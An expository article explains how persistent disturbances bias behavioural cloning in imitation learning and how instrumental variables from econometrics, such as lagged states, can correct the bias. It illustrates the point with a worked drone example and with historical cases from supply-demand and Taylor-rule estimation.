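# Instrumental variable methods for imitation learning under persistent disturbances

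## How a persistent disturbance misleads a learner that copies an expert

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a skill from recordings of an expert, called demonstrations. Each demonstration is a sequence of states and actions. The state s_t is what the sensors measure at time step t, such as a drone's position. The action a_t is what the drone is then made to do, such as take a certain heading. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state, and the program has to find one as close as possible to the expert's policy, π_E.

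Behavioural cloning is the simplest way to copy an expert. It fits an ordinary regression from the recorded states to the recorded actions, choosing the policy with the smallest average squared error. It needs no simulator, measure of success or further contact with the expert. Park and Levine (2026) say in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* that modern large-scale robot control relies mainly on cloning and imitation learning.

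Regression recovers the expert's rule only if the unintended part of each action is uncorrelated with the state. In that case, the unintended parts average out over many recordings. A persistent disturbance violates this condition because it affects the actions and, through them, the states that follow. More data does not remove the resulting error. Instrumental variable methods, which come from econometrics, aim to remove it by using recorded quantities that the disturbance could not have affected, usually earlier states.

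### The pilot in the wind

The standard example comes from Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise*. A pilot demonstrates how to fly a quadcopter in a straight line on a windy day. The pilot means to fly straight, the wind pushes the craft about, and the recordings are full of swerves. The logged action is the heading the craft took, which differs from the heading the pilot wanted:

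a_t = π_E(s_t) + e_t

The disturbance e_t is the part of the recorded action that the expert did not intend. The pilot in this account responds to the craft's position and has no separate knowledge of the wind.

A gust from the left pushes the pilot's previous action to the right, which carries the craft to the right of the intended line. The gust is still blowing, so it pushes the current action to the right as well. The log therefore pairs a position that is too far right with an action that steers further right, even though the pilot wanted to steer back. The gust is a confounder, an unrecorded variable that affects both the input and the output of a regression. A learner that fits the log closely will pick up some of this pattern, and Swamy and colleagues describe the result as a policy that turns further left when it is already on the left.

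Wind can easily affect several successive actions because they come so close together. The autonomous helicopter that Ng, Kim and colleagues describe in *Autonomous helicopter flight via Reinforcement Learning* needed a new control action every fiftieth of a second, so a one-second gust would affect fifty actions in a row.

A constant wind is a different and milder problem. It shifts every action by the same amount, so the regression absorbs the shift into the policy's constant term and still gets the response to position right. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) sets the average disturbance to zero by convention, since any other average can be counted as a constant in the expert's policy. The drawback is that nobody can tell from the log alone whether a craft drifts left because of a prevailing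 wind or because the pilot habitually leans that way. Instrumental variables address the problem caused by wind that varies slowly.

Swamy and colleagues list other cases with the same structure. A seller chooses a profit margin based on demand, but the recorded price also reflects the cost of raw materials. In intensive care, a doctor decides on treatment based on symptoms, but a second illness can also affect whether the patient receives it. In shared control of a machine, the automatic assistance changes the motion the user intended. Zeng, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables*, add the example of a tired or distracted driver, whose condition affects both the car's speed and the steering.

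In the drone case, recording the position of the pilot's stick instead of the drone's heading would be an easy fix, because it would give the learner the intended action directly.

### Why short-lived noise does no such harm

Suppose instead that the wind at each step were independent of the wind at every earlier step. The craft's state s_t depends only on earlier winds, so it would be independent of the wind at time t. Among the times when the craft was a metre to the right, the wind would have pushed right about as often as left. With enough data, regression would average out these pushes and recover the pilot's rule.

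Robotics researchers sometimes add noise on purpose that is independent from one time step to the next. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies demonstrations in which such noise is added to the actions the expert executes, while each state is still labeled with the action the expert intended. The paper reports that collecting data this way improves cloning. The noise doesn't mislead the learner because it is independent over time and doesn't enter the labels, either of which would be enough.

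A logging error is also harmless, even if it persists. If an instrument misreports the heading by an amount that drifts slowly and averages zero, but the craft flies as the pilot intended, the error does not affect the craft's position. A disturbance misleads the learner only if it moves the craft and is still present at the next action.

Successive actions can also be correlated because of the expert's plan, without any disturbance. Park and Levine hypothesise that human demonstrations are strongly correlated over time, partly because people follow plans: someone who has decided to grasp a block from the left keeps moving left for many steps. Their scripted demonstrators behave this way in simulation. On two tasks, policies that chose each action from the current state alone failed almost completely, even with unlimited fresh demonstrations and no simulated wind. A good imitator should reproduce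 a plan, which is part of what the expert intends, but not the effects of a gust, even though the two can look much alike in a log.

### Observing a state and being placed in one

More precisely, the distinction is between two averages. Behavioural cloning estimates the first, E[a | s], which is the average recorded action over all moments when the state was s. The second, E[a | do(s)], is the average action if somebody placed the expert in state s, with the disturbance unrelated to s. The "do" notation, from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, marks an intervention rather than an observation.

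Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, explain the difference between observing and intervening with a lawn sprinkler and a slippery pavement. People water their lawns more at some times of year than at others, and the season also affects the rain, which makes the pavement slippery too. Records of days on which the sprinkler ran for ten minutes therefore mix the sprinkler's effect with the season's. Going outside and running the sprinkler for ten minutes removes the season's influence on the sprinkler, which isolates the sprinkler's own effect.

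The same is true of the drone. Drones that end up a metre to the right are disproportionately ones that the wind has just blown there, and the same wind is probably still pushing them. If someone had carried a drone to that spot by hand, its position would give no information about the wind.

Now let each shock last for exactly two actions. Write e_t = u_t + u_{t-1}, where the u are independent of one another and have mean zero. Swamy and colleagues work out both averages for this case:

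E[a_t | do(s_t)] = π_E(s_t) + E[u_t] + E[u_{t-1}] = π_E(s_t)

E[a_t | s_t] = π_E(s_t) + E[u_t] + E[u_{t-1} | s_t] = π_E(s_t) + E[u_{t-1} | s_t]

The current shock u_t drops out of both lines, but the previous shock u_{t-1} drops out of only the first, because in the second the position carries information about it. The remaining term, E[u_{t-1} | s_t], is the cloning error.

Shao and colleagues show that giving the learner more information, such as every earlier state and action in the flight, does not fix this. The average disturbance given the whole history is also not zero, since a longer history is, if anything, better evidence of the wind's direction. The learner predicts the recorded action more accurately but still misjudges what the expert intended.

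### The size of the error in a simple case

A drone on a line is enough to put numbers on this. Let the state be its distance from the target and let it move according to

s_{t+1} = A s_t + B a_t, with a_t = K s_t + e_t

and A = B = 1, K = -0.5. The pilot corrects half of the deviation at every step. Without wind, each deviation shrinks by the factor λ = A + BK = 0.5 per step, which control engineers call the closed-loop factor. The disturbance is again e_t = u_t + u_{t-1}, and each u has variance σ².

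Here is what the log holds if a single shock of size 1 strikes a drone that was on target, with no other wind before or after:

| Step | State | Intended action | Disturbance | Recorded action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | -0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | -0.75 | 0 | -0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | -0.375 | 0 | -0.375 |

The error comes from step 1, when the drone is off to the right and the pilot wants to go left, but the recorded action goes right. From step 2 onwards, the recorded actions follow the pilot's rule. If the flight continues until the drone has settled, the products of state and action sum to -1 and the squared states sum to 4. A least-squares line through the origin therefore has slope -0.25, while the pilot's rule has slope -0.5.

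That is no accident of the single shock. With shocks at every step, substituting the action into the motion gives s_t = λ s_{t-1} + B(u_{t-1} + u_{t-2}). The earlier state s_{t-1} contains only u_{t-2} and older shocks, so the one shock that s_t and e_t have in common is u_{t-1}, and

Cov(s_t, e_t) = Bσ²

For the variance of the state, take the variance of both sides of the equation of motion. Once the process has settled down, the variance is the same at every step:

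Var(s_t) = λ² Var(s_t) + 2B²σ² + 2λB · Bσ²

The last term is there because the state and the disturbance move together. Solving gives

Var(s_t) = 2B²σ² / (1 - λ)

A regression of actions on states returns the true slope K plus the ratio of covariance to variance, so the bias of cloning is

Cov(s_t, e_t) / Var(s_t) = (1 - λ) / (2B)

In the example the bias is 0.25, so cloning learns -0.25 instead of the pilot's -0.5. The bias does not depend on the number of recordings or on σ², so neither more data nor a lighter wind of the same kind reduces it. When A = 1 the bias simplifies to -K/2, and cloning therefore learns half of the pilot's correction, however strongly the pilot corrects.

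The usual safeguard of testing the policy on recordings held back from training will not reveal the mistake, because the wrong policy scores better than the true rule on the error that cloning minimizes. On new recordings made in the same wind conditions, the clone has a mean squared error of 1.75σ², while the pilot's true rule has an error of 2σ², the variance of the disturbance.

When the clone flies in the same wind, its closed-loop factor is A - 0.25B = 0.75. Substituting this factor for λ in the variance formula gives 8σ², compared with the pilot's 4σ², so the clone's typical deviation from the target is about 41 per cent larger. The wind affects the clone in two ways, because the clone has partly learned to go along with it and because it is still blowing. Swamy (2022), in *Causal confounds in sequential decision making*, describes the same two stages in words: correlated noise changes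 the apparent slope of the line, and the learner then deviates even further than the expert did.

The bias is large in this example partly because only the wind ever moves the drone off target, so every deviation in the log reflects the wind. A second source of movement, independent at each step, would reduce the bias if it shifted the position without entering the recorded action. If its variance were 3σ², the variance of the state would double to 8σ², the covariance with the disturbance would not change, and the bias would halve to 0.125. Demonstrations that start from many different positions help for much the same reason.

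Longer-lasting noise has the opposite effect. *Hierarchical Policy Learning via Spectral Decomposition* (2026), a robotics paper, models the unsteadiness of human operators as a drift in which each step keeps a fraction ρ of the previous noise and adds a fresh shock. It sets ρ between about 0.4 and 0.6 for mild noise and between 0.6 and 0.9 for severe noise. In the one-line drone, this drift with ρ = 0.9 would leave cloning with a slope of about -0.03, which is almost no correction. On one set of ten simulated manipulation tasks, a comparison method in the paper fell from 94 per cent success with clean demonstrations to 77.5 per cent with mild noise and 63.8 per cent with severe noise. These results are consistent with persistent noise misleading the learner, but the severe setting also had larger bursts of corrective movement, so it is hard to say how much of the fall persistence caused.

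Control engineers see a similar bias in the opposite task, learning how a machine responds to its inputs while a controller is running it. The controller reacts to past outputs, which contain past noise. *Finite-Time Markov-Parameter Identification of LTI Systems Using Non-Causal FIR Models* (2026) points out that the input can then be correlated with the noise, which can bias ordinary least squares.

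### What the learner should recover

Whether E[a | s] is a mistake depends on the purpose. It is the right quantity for forecasting where a piloted drone will go next, because the forecast should include the wind. A learner that will fly the drone needs the pilot's intended action, since the wind will add its own effect. Swamy and colleagues define the goal as matching an expert who has the same information as the learner, and they judge success under the same noise distribution as in the demonstrations. They expect that on a calmer day, a learner that has recovered the pilot's intended actions will fly straighter than the pilot did in the demonstrations. A guarantee for changed weather also requires assuming that the demonstrations cover the states the learner will reach in that weather.

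DAgger, an interactive algorithm from 2011, learns the expert's intention directly by asking the expert for the right action in the situations in question. The wind does not affect the answer. In the slides for their 2022 paper, Swamy and colleagues mark this interactive approach as consistent under lasting noise, meaning that it arrives at the right policy with enough data. They mark cloning as inconsistent, along with online methods in which a learner practises in the environment and compares its behaviour with the demonstrations. But an expert who will answer questions on demand is often unavailable, and both Swamy and colleagues and Shao and colleagues take on the harder task of learning from a fixed set of recordings.

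Shao and colleagues note that if the disturbance at every step is correlated with the disturbance at every other step, a learner cannot separate it from what the expert meant to do without some further assumption. They argue that real noise is usually less persistent, and give wind as an example of a disturbance whose effect fades. A drone's position recorded before a gust began is unaffected by that gust, but it still partly determines where the drone is now.

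## Instrumental variables in econometrics, 1928 to the 1990s

Economists had a similar problem with market data a century ago. When the price of butter rises, buyers want less of it (the demand curve) and producers make more of it (the supply curve). Each recorded pair of price and quantity is a point where the two curves crossed, and both curves shift from year to year for unrecorded reasons. A regression of quantity on price therefore mixes the two curves and may not recover either of them.

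In 1914 the economist Henry Moore published what he took to be a new type of demand curve for pig iron, in which sales rose with prices. The economist Philip Wright reviewed the book a year later. *Who Invented Instrumental Variable Regression?* (Stock and Trebbi, 2003) recounts his objection that Moore might have found the supply curve, traced out by shifts in demand. *Philip G. Wright, directed acyclic graphs, and instrumental variables* (2025) reprints his warning to ironmasters against tripling output in the hope that prices would rise. Moore's curve described observed markets and could not be used to predict the effect of an intervention.

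Wright published a solution in 1928, in an appendix to a book about tariffs on animal and vegetable oils. He proposed finding a recorded factor that shifts one curve but not the other. For instance, when a substitute for butter becomes more expensive, buyers turn to butter. This shifts the demand curve but not the supply curve, so the price and quantity of butter move along the supply curve.

In symbols, let O and P be the percentage deviations of output and price from their averages, b the response of supply to price, and S the shift of the supply curve in a given year:

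O = bP + S

Now multiply every term by A, the deviation in the substitute's price, and add up over all the years:

ΣAO = bΣAP + ΣAS

The substitute's price is unrelated to the conditions of butter production, so the last sum is zero apart from chance, and b = ΣAO / ΣAP. Wright called this "the method of introducing external factors" and applied it to butter and flaxseed. Some historians credited the appendix to his son Sewall, a geneticist whose path diagrams appear in it, but Stock and Trebbi compared the two men's writing styles and concluded that Philip wrote it. The single-equation argument went unnoticed until economists at the Cowles Commission, a research group, worked it out again after the Second World War.

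### Three conditions and a ratio

In general, a researcher wants the slope β in

Y = βX + e

where e stands for everything else that affects Y and is correlated with X. For the drone, X is the position, Y is the logged action, β is the pilot's K and e is the wind. An instrument Z has to meet three conditions, which Swamy and colleagues also use:

- Independence: Z is unrelated to the confounder. The substitute's price does not depend on how many dairy cows fell ill this year.
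- Exclusion: Z affects Y only through X. A dearer substitute changes butter output only by changing the price of butter.
- Relevance: Z is related to X. The substitute's price really does move the price of butter.

Taking the covariance of both sides of the equation with Z gives

Cov(Z,Y) = β Cov(Z,X) + Cov(Z,e)

Exclusion is the reason Z has no term of its own in the equation for Y. Independence makes the last covariance zero, and relevance makes it possible to divide by Cov(Z,X). What remains is the ratio estimator:

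β = Cov(Z,Y) / Cov(Z,X)

Ordinary regression is the special case in which X serves as its own instrument, and it fails here because X violates independence.

Only relevance is easy to check, by regressing X on Z. *Relative Bias Under Imperfect Identification in Observational Causal Inference* (2025) explains that in a linear model, independence and exclusion each require a coefficient to be exactly zero, and that these coefficients describe links that bypass X or run through the unrecorded confounder. With a single instrument, these assumptions can't be tested by checking whether the residuals, Y minus the fitted βX, are correlated with Z, because the ratio estimate makes this correlation zero in the sample whether or not the instrument is valid. *Instrumental Variables* (2014) describes exclusion as typically the most controversial of the assumptions, although in some settings it has consequences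 that data can contradict. Extra instruments also allow a partial check, the overidentification test. The researcher has to justify whatever remains untested using knowledge of how the data arose.

### Two-stage least squares

With several instruments there are several ratios, and two-stage least squares, which dates from the 1950s, combines them. Londschien (2025) describes the steps in *A statistician's guide to weak-instrument-robust inference in instrumental variables regression*. The first stage regresses X on all the instruments to get the fitted values, X̂. The second stage regresses Y on X̂, and the slope is the estimate.

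To see why this works, write X = X̂ + V, where V is the part of X that the instruments do not predict. Substituting gives

Y = βX̂ + (βV + e)

The instruments are uncorrelated with e, so X̂ is too, and all of X's correlation with the confounder comes through V. Since V is also uncorrelated with X̂, the bracketed term acts as ordinary noise in the second regression. With one instrument, the procedure reduces to the ratio Cov(Z,Y)/Cov(Z,X). The fitted values are πZ, with π = Cov(Z,X)/Var(Z), so the slope of Y on πZ is Cov(Z,Y)/(π Var(Z)), which equals that ratio.

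Londschien also describes two-stage least squares in an equivalent way, as choosing the β that minimizes the part of the error Y - βX that the instruments can predict, whereas ordinary regression minimizes the whole error. Curved policies require this second description, because applying a curved function to an average position does not give the average action.

### Past values as instruments

A flight log contains no outside factor like the price of a substitute. Economists who followed the same firms or people over several years often had no outside factor either, so they used past values of the series they were studying as instruments. They reasoned that a shock cannot affect earlier events. If this year's error does not carry over from earlier years, last year's values are independent of it, and they usually still help predict this year's values.

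The standard case is a panel, a set of records on many firms over several years. Let y_{i,t} be employment at firm i in year t:

y_{i,t} = α y_{i,t-1} + μ_i + u_{i,t}

The term μ_i is a lasting trait of the firm, such as good management. It raises employment every year, so it confounds the regression of this year's employment on last year's. Subtracting the previous year's equation removes it:

y_{i,t} - y_{i,t-1} = α (y_{i,t-1} - y_{i,t-2}) + (u_{i,t} - u_{i,t-1})

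The subtraction creates a new confounder, because the shock u_{i,t-1} is in both y_{i,t-1} on the right-hand side and the error. In 1981, Anderson and Hsiao proposed using y_{i,t-2}, or its change from the year before, as an instrument, since both precede that shock. Arellano and Bond (1991), in *Some Tests of Specification for Panel Data*, also used y_{i,t-3}, y_{i,t-4} and earlier levels as instruments, as Kripfganz explains in *xtdpdgmm*.

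The error in this equation, u_t - u_{t-1}, has almost the same form as the wind in the drone example, u_t + u_{t-1}. Each shock lasts for two periods, so in both cases the instrument is a value from before the older shock, u_{t-1}.

This approach assumes that the shocks u are uncorrelated from year to year. If each u is correlated with the one before but not with earlier ones, y_{i,t-2} contains a shock correlated with u_{i,t-1}, and the first valid instrument is y_{i,t-3}. The Stata command *xtdpd* can fit models with such short-lived correlation, but the researcher has to know where the correlation stops. If it fades without ever reaching zero, no lag is a strictly valid instrument. Arellano and Bond therefore proposed a test for serial correlation in the residuals. Differenced errors in neighbouring years share a shock by construction, but those two years apart should be uncorrelated,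 so a correlation between them suggests that the usual instruments are invalid.

Some applied economists replaced this year's value of X in the regression with last year's. *On the Practice of Lagging Variables To Avoid Simultaneity* shows that this makes the estimates inconsistent. The lagged value can instead serve as an instrument if it predicts X well enough and does not itself belong in the equation.

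The proviso that the earlier state must not itself belong in the equation matters because, although a later shock cannot cause an earlier state, that state may still affect the present outcome by a second route. Thams, Søndergaard and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying Causal Effects using Instrumental Time Series*, study an outside instrument that depends on its own past values, in a system where the outcome also depends on its past. They prove that using the instrument's recent value as an ordinary instrument generally gives the wrong answer, because its older values affect both that recent value and, through the system's past, the outcome. A pilot could create a similar problem by judging speed from the last two positions. The previous position would then affect the action directly, so exclusion would fail.

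### The previous position of the drone

In the running example, the instrument is Z = s_{t-1}. Exclusion holds because the pilot reacts only to the current position. Z contains only shocks older than the two in e_t, so Cov(s_{t-1}, e_t) = 0.

For relevance, use the equation of motion s_t = λ s_{t-1} + B e_{t-1}, along with the values from the previous section, Var(s_t) = 4σ² and Cov(s_t, e_t) = σ²:

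Cov(s_{t-1}, s_t) = 0.5 · 4σ² + σ² = 3σ²

The correlation between successive positions is therefore 3/4, or 0.75. The covariance with the action is

Cov(s_{t-1}, a_t) = K · 3σ² + 0 = -1.5σ²

and the ratio is -1.5/3 = -0.5, exactly the pilot's rule. Cloning gave -0.25. Replacing the current position with the previous one, as in the economists' shortcut, would give -1.5/4 = -0.375, which is still wrong.

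The single gust tabulated earlier shows how this works. The ratio estimator weights each action by the state one step earlier. The drone was still at 0 at step 0, so the misleading action at step 1 gets no weight. Over the rest of the flight, the products of previous state and action sum to -1.5 and the products of previous and current state sum to 3, so the ratio is again -0.5.

### Slightly invalid instruments

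Suppose now that Z is not quite independent of the disturbance. Dividing the covariance equation by Cov(Z,X) shows that, with unlimited data, the ratio estimator settles at

β + Cov(Z,e) / Cov(Z,X)

Ordinary regression settles at β + Cov(X,e)/Var(X). Bound, Jaeger and Baker (1995), in *Problems With Instrumental Variables Estimation*, divide one bias by the other. Writing ρ for a correlation, they get

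bias of IV / bias of ordinary regression = ρ(Z,e) / (ρ(X,e) · ρ(Z,X))

The instrument's strength, ρ(Z,X), is in the denominator, so a weak instrument magnifies any violation. In the drone example, where ρ(X,e) is about 0.35, suppose the instrument has a correlation of just 0.05 with the disturbance. If it is as strong as the previous state, at 0.75, its bias is 19 per cent of cloning's and the learned slope is about -0.45. The correlation between the current state and past ones halves with each further step back, and is only 0.09 four steps back. An instrument this weak, with the same violation, has a bias one and a half times as large as cloning's, and the learned slope is -0.12.

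Bound and colleagues had in mind a 1991 study by Joshua Angrist and Alan Krueger, which estimated how much an extra year of schooling raises earnings. Able people may both stay in school longer and earn more, so Angrist and Krueger used a man's quarter of birth as an instrument for schooling. American children usually started school in the autumn of the year they turned six and had to stay until sixteen. Those born early in the year were older when they started, so they could leave with less schooling.

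Quarter of birth has a real but very small association with schooling. Among men born in the 1930s, those born in the first quarter had about 0.1 years less schooling than the others and earned 1.1 per cent less, which implies a return of roughly 11 per cent per year of schooling. Bound and colleagues found that, in the 1980 census, the families of young children born in the first quarter had incomes about 2.4 per cent lower than other families. Since income partly carries over from parents to children, they calculated that this difference alone could lower the sons' wages by about 0.95 per cent. Divided by the 0.1-year difference in schooling, this would add 9.5 percentage points to the apparent return on a year of school, more than the entire ordinary regression estimate of 6.3 per cent. The census children were only a stand-in for men born half a century earlier, so this does not prove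 that the instrument was invalid, but it does show that a small difference in family background could account for most of the estimated return.

### Weak instruments and the rule of ten

A weak instrument causes problems even when it is valid, because the first stage is estimated from a finite sample. With enough instruments, the first-stage regression fits some of the variation in X by chance, including variation that comes from the confounder. The fitted values then carry part of the confounding into the second stage and bias the estimate towards that of ordinary regression.

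Bound and colleagues showed how uninformative instruments can mislead, using a test that Krueger suggested. They replaced each man's quarter of birth with a random one and ran the analysis again on 329,509 men, 500 times for each version of the model. The random instruments contained no information about schooling, yet the estimated return averaged 6.0 to 6.2 per cent, almost the same as ordinary regression. In the versions with about 180 instruments, the standard errors averaged only 1.5 percentage points, so the meaningless estimates looked precise. A learner that used dozens of old states as instruments for a drone's position could drift back towards the cloned policy in the same way.

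The first-stage F statistic did show that the fake quarters of birth had almost no explanatory power. It compares the variation in X that the instruments explain, per instrument, with the variation they leave unexplained, and it is around 1 when they explain nothing. With the real quarters of birth, F was 13.5 for three instruments but below 2 in some versions with many instruments. Bound and colleagues urged researchers to report F routinely.

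Staiger and Stock (1997), in *Instrumental Variables Regression with Weak Instruments*, found 18 articles in the *American Economic Review* from 1988 to 1992 that used two-stage least squares, and none reported a first-stage F. Their theory kept the expected F fixed as the sample grew, whereas the standard theory lets it rise without limit. They showed that a statistically significant first stage does not guarantee a small bias. In one case with ten instruments, a significance test would almost always detect the instruments' effect on X, but the estimate still had a quarter of the bias of ordinary regression. They also reanalysed the schooling data with methods better suited to weak instruments and got returns of 8 to 10 per cent, with wide margins of error. This supported Angrist and Krueger's conclusion that ordinary regression, if anything, understates the return, though it did not address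 the concern about family income.

This work led to the rule of thumb that F should exceed 10. According to Londschien, this threshold limits the bias to about a tenth of the bias in ordinary regression and ensures that a nominal 95 per cent confidence interval contains the true value at least 85 per cent of the time.

Economists have since argued over whether a threshold of 10 is too low. In *Valid t-ratio Inference for IV*, Lee, McCrary and colleagues calculated that, with one instrument, a t-test using the usual cut-off of 1.96 has a true error rate of 5 per cent only if F is above 104.7. A researcher who keeps the F threshold of 10 must raise the t-ratio cut-off to 3.43. *A Practical Guide to Weak Instruments* (2021) recommends an F of at least 50 for studies of schooling and earnings.

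Angrist and Kolesár (2021), in *One Instrument to Rule Them All*, think the concern about weak instruments is exaggerated when there is just one instrument. The strict thresholds for F guard against the worst case, in which the disturbance is almost perfectly correlated with the part of X that the instrument does not predict. If that correlation is below about 0.76, a nominal 5 per cent test rejects a true value less than 10 per cent of the time, however weak the instrument, because the standard error grows along with the bias. They found correlations of at most 0.47 in three well-known studies, and the correlation for the drone is about 0.53 with the previous state as the instrument. They also show that discarding studies with a low F makes the bias worse, since an F can exceed the threshold by chance.

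A high F also does not show that an instrument is valid or that the researcher's choices were sound. *Testing Whether Flexible Controls Change the IV Estimate* (2026) cites an argument by Stevenson that bias can be substantial even with an F above 200 when researchers have discretion over what they report.

The Anderson–Rubin test, from 1949, does not require a threshold for instrument strength. For each candidate slope b, it checks whether the instrument predicts Y - bX. If b is the true slope, Y - bX is the disturbance, which a valid instrument cannot predict. The confidence interval consists of all the slopes that the test does not reject. With a weak instrument, the test may reject almost no slopes, and the wide interval correctly reflects the uncertainty.

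Successive steps in a flight log are not independent observations. In a log of 1,000 steps from the example, the usual formula gives an F well over 1,000 for the previous state and only about 10 for the state four steps back. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) notes that serial correlation makes the benchmark of 10 harder to interpret, and recommends a corrected statistic, the effective F, for such data.

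## Recovering decision rules from lagged instruments, 2000 to 2021

Central bank officials look at inflation and the output gap, which is the percentage by which national output differs from the level the economy can sustain, and then set a short-term interest rate. Economists who want to know the officials' rule have only the recorded states and actions, so they face the same problem as a program that imitates a pilot. Many of them have used data from earlier quarters as instruments.

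The rule they look for is usually a version of the Taylor rule, which the economist John Taylor proposed in 1993. In its simplest form it is

i_t = r + φπ_t + e_t

where i_t is the interest rate, π_t is inflation, r is a constant and φ is the bank's response to inflation. If φ is above 1, the bank raises the rate by more than inflation has risen, so borrowing becomes dearer even after allowing for inflation. Economists call this the Taylor principle. The disturbance e_t covers everything else that moves the rate. Cochrane (2011), in *Determinacy and Identification with Taylor Rules*, lists responses to financial crises and exchange rates, and errors in measuring what the economy can sustain. Such things can easily last for more than a quarter.

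When the bank sets a higher rate than its rule prescribes, inflation falls. High disturbances therefore coincide with low inflation, and ordinary regression underestimates φ. In standard models inflation responds within the same quarter, so the regression is biased even if each disturbance is independent of the last. The drone's position, by contrast, depends only on earlier winds.

### Earlier quarters as instruments

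The best-known estimates come from Clarida, Gali and Gertler (1998), in *Monetary Policy Rules and Macroeconomic Stability*, a working paper that appeared in a journal in 2000. They assumed that the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, reacts to the inflation it expects and moves its rate gradually towards a target. Writing x_t for the output gap, and m₁ and m₂ for the weights on the two previous rates, their condition is

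E[(i_t - m₁i_{t-1} - m₂i_{t-2} - (1 - m₁ - m₂)(α + φπ_{t+1} + γx_t)) z_t] = 0

The large bracket is the part of the interest rate that the rule does not explain, and z_t stands for the instruments. The 24 instruments are the last four quarters of inflation, the output gap, the interest rate, money growth, commodity-price inflation and the difference between long-term and short-term rates. The generalized method of moments (GMM) chooses the coefficients that bring the sample averages of the bracket times each instrument as close to zero as possible. Two-stage least squares is a special case of GMM.

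The condition depends on two assumptions. Nobody recorded what the Fed expected, so Clarida and colleagues used the inflation that followed, which puts the Fed's forecasting error into the bracket. If the Fed forecasts sensibly, that error is unrelated to anything the Fed knew beforehand, including the instruments. The policy disturbance, also in the bracket, is unrelated to the instruments only if it does not carry over from earlier quarters.

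The Fed's estimated response to inflation was below 1 before Paul Volcker became chairman in 1979 and above 1 afterwards. Clarida and colleagues inferred that the earlier policy could have allowed self-fulfilling swings in inflation, while the later policy was stabilizing. This explanation of how the United States overcame high inflation therefore depends partly on whether lagged data were valid instruments.

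Jondeau, Le Bihan and Gallès (2004), in *Assessing Generalized Method-of-Moments Estimates of the Federal Reserve Reaction Function*, found reason to doubt such estimates because they varied with the estimation method. They estimated a similar rule for 1979 to 2000, using four lags of the interest rate, inflation and the output gap. The standard form of GMM gave an inflation response of 2.63, and two other forms gave 3.59 and 3.62. Maximum likelihood, which fits a small model of the whole economy together with the rule, gave 1.88.

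Because the sample covered only 85 quarters, they checked whether chance could explain the gap. They simulated 2,000 histories of that length in which the true response was 1.88 and the policy disturbances were independent. Standard GMM estimates averaged 1.96, an error far too small to explain the estimate of 2.63. They then examined the part of the interest rate that the maximum-likelihood rule left unexplained. From 1987 onwards, its autocorrelation was 0.74 at one quarter and 0.38 at one year.

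Jondeau and colleagues link this persistence to a change in the rule in about 1987, when Alan Greenspan succeeded Volcker. If an economist fits one rule to two chairmen with different habits, the errors can stay on the same side for years. A flight log that pools two pilots could produce the same persistent errors even on a calm day. When Jondeau and colleagues used only the data from mid-1987 onwards, GMM and maximum likelihood nearly agreed. Once they corrected the overidentification test for the small sample, it did not reject any of the versions, and their simulations showed that it had very little power to detect a change of rule.

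### A case in which no lag works

Cochrane's objection is more fundamental. He argues that under the economic theory that Clarida and colleagues used to interpret their estimates, neither regression nor lagged instruments can recover φ. His simplest example has two equations. One is the Taylor rule, with a disturbance that fades gradually:

e_t = ρe_{t-1} + u_t

where u_t is a new, independent shock. The other equation sets the interest rate equal to a constant real return plus the inflation that people expect next period, i_t = r + E_t[π_{t+1}]. Putting the two together gives

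E_t[π_{t+1}] = φπ_t + e_t

If φ is above 1, inflation explodes along every path except one, and the theory assumes that people settle on the path that stays bounded. To find it, suppose that inflation is a fixed multiple of the disturbance, π_t = he_t. Expected inflation is then hρe_t, so hρ = φh + 1 and

π_t = -e_t / (φ - ρ)

Inflation and the disturbance are perfectly correlated. Substituting e_t = -(φ - ρ)π_t back into the Taylor rule leaves

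i_t = r + ρπ_t

A regression of the interest rate on inflation therefore returns ρ, the persistence of the disturbance, whatever the value of φ. If φ is 1.5 and ρ is 0.8, the regression gives 0.8, and a bank that follows the Taylor principle appears to violate it. Lagged instruments also return ρ, because the last equation also holds between the values of i_t and π_t predicted from past data. If ρ is zero, the lags are independent of the disturbance, but they no longer predict inflation and so are irrelevant.

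Cochrane also does not accept that instruments from elsewhere in the economy would help. The same theory advises a central bank to adjust its rate in response to other shocks, such as changes in costs. Those adjustments become part of e_t, so the other shocks are not independent of it. He adds that φ describes how the bank would react if inflation left the bounded path, which in the theory never happens. We therefore cannot learn φ from the data, just as we cannot learn from a flight log how a pilot would react to a position that the drone never reaches.

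The two-equation model is extreme because only policy disturbances move inflation. Carvalho, Nechio and Tristão (2021), in *Taylor Rule Estimation by OLS*, show that adding other persistent shocks can make lagged variables relevant even when the policy disturbance is independent over time. Lagged variables are then valid instruments. They also cite the economist Eric Sims, who found that Cochrane's result depends on a particular assumption about the policy rule. Cochrane maintains that the same difficulties arise in larger models. Both sides agree that lagged variables are generally invalid if the policy disturbance persists.

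### When ordinary regression does as well

Because nobody can be sure that the instruments are valid, Carvalho and colleagues asked how large the error of ordinary regression is.

Suppose inflation is π_t = -ge_t + h_t, where g is the effect of the policy disturbance on inflation and h_t collects everything unrelated to it. Let γ now be the share of the variance of inflation that comes from policy disturbances, so γ = g²Var(e)/Var(π). The bias of ordinary regression is

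Cov(π_t, e_t) / Var(π_t) = -g Var(e) / Var(π) = -γ/g

For a given g, the bias is proportional to γ. In Cochrane's example γ is 1 and g is 1/(φ - ρ), so the bias is ρ - φ and the regression returns ρ, as before. The bias can be small if policy disturbances cause only a small part of the movement in inflation. For the same reason, a second source of movement halved the bias of cloning in the drone example.

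They tested the idea first in a small model of the economy with a true inflation response of 1.5. They simulated 50,000 histories of 80 quarters and estimated the rule by ordinary regression and by GMM with two lags of inflation and the output gap as instruments. To give GMM an advantage, they discarded samples that failed the overidentification test. With independent policy disturbances, ordinary regression averaged 1.476 and GMM averaged 1.499. GMM was almost unbiased, but its estimates varied so much more that its mean squared error was 57 per cent higher. When the disturbances had a persistence of 0.8, both methods averaged 1.303, so the lagged instruments removed none of the bias, and they still added variance.

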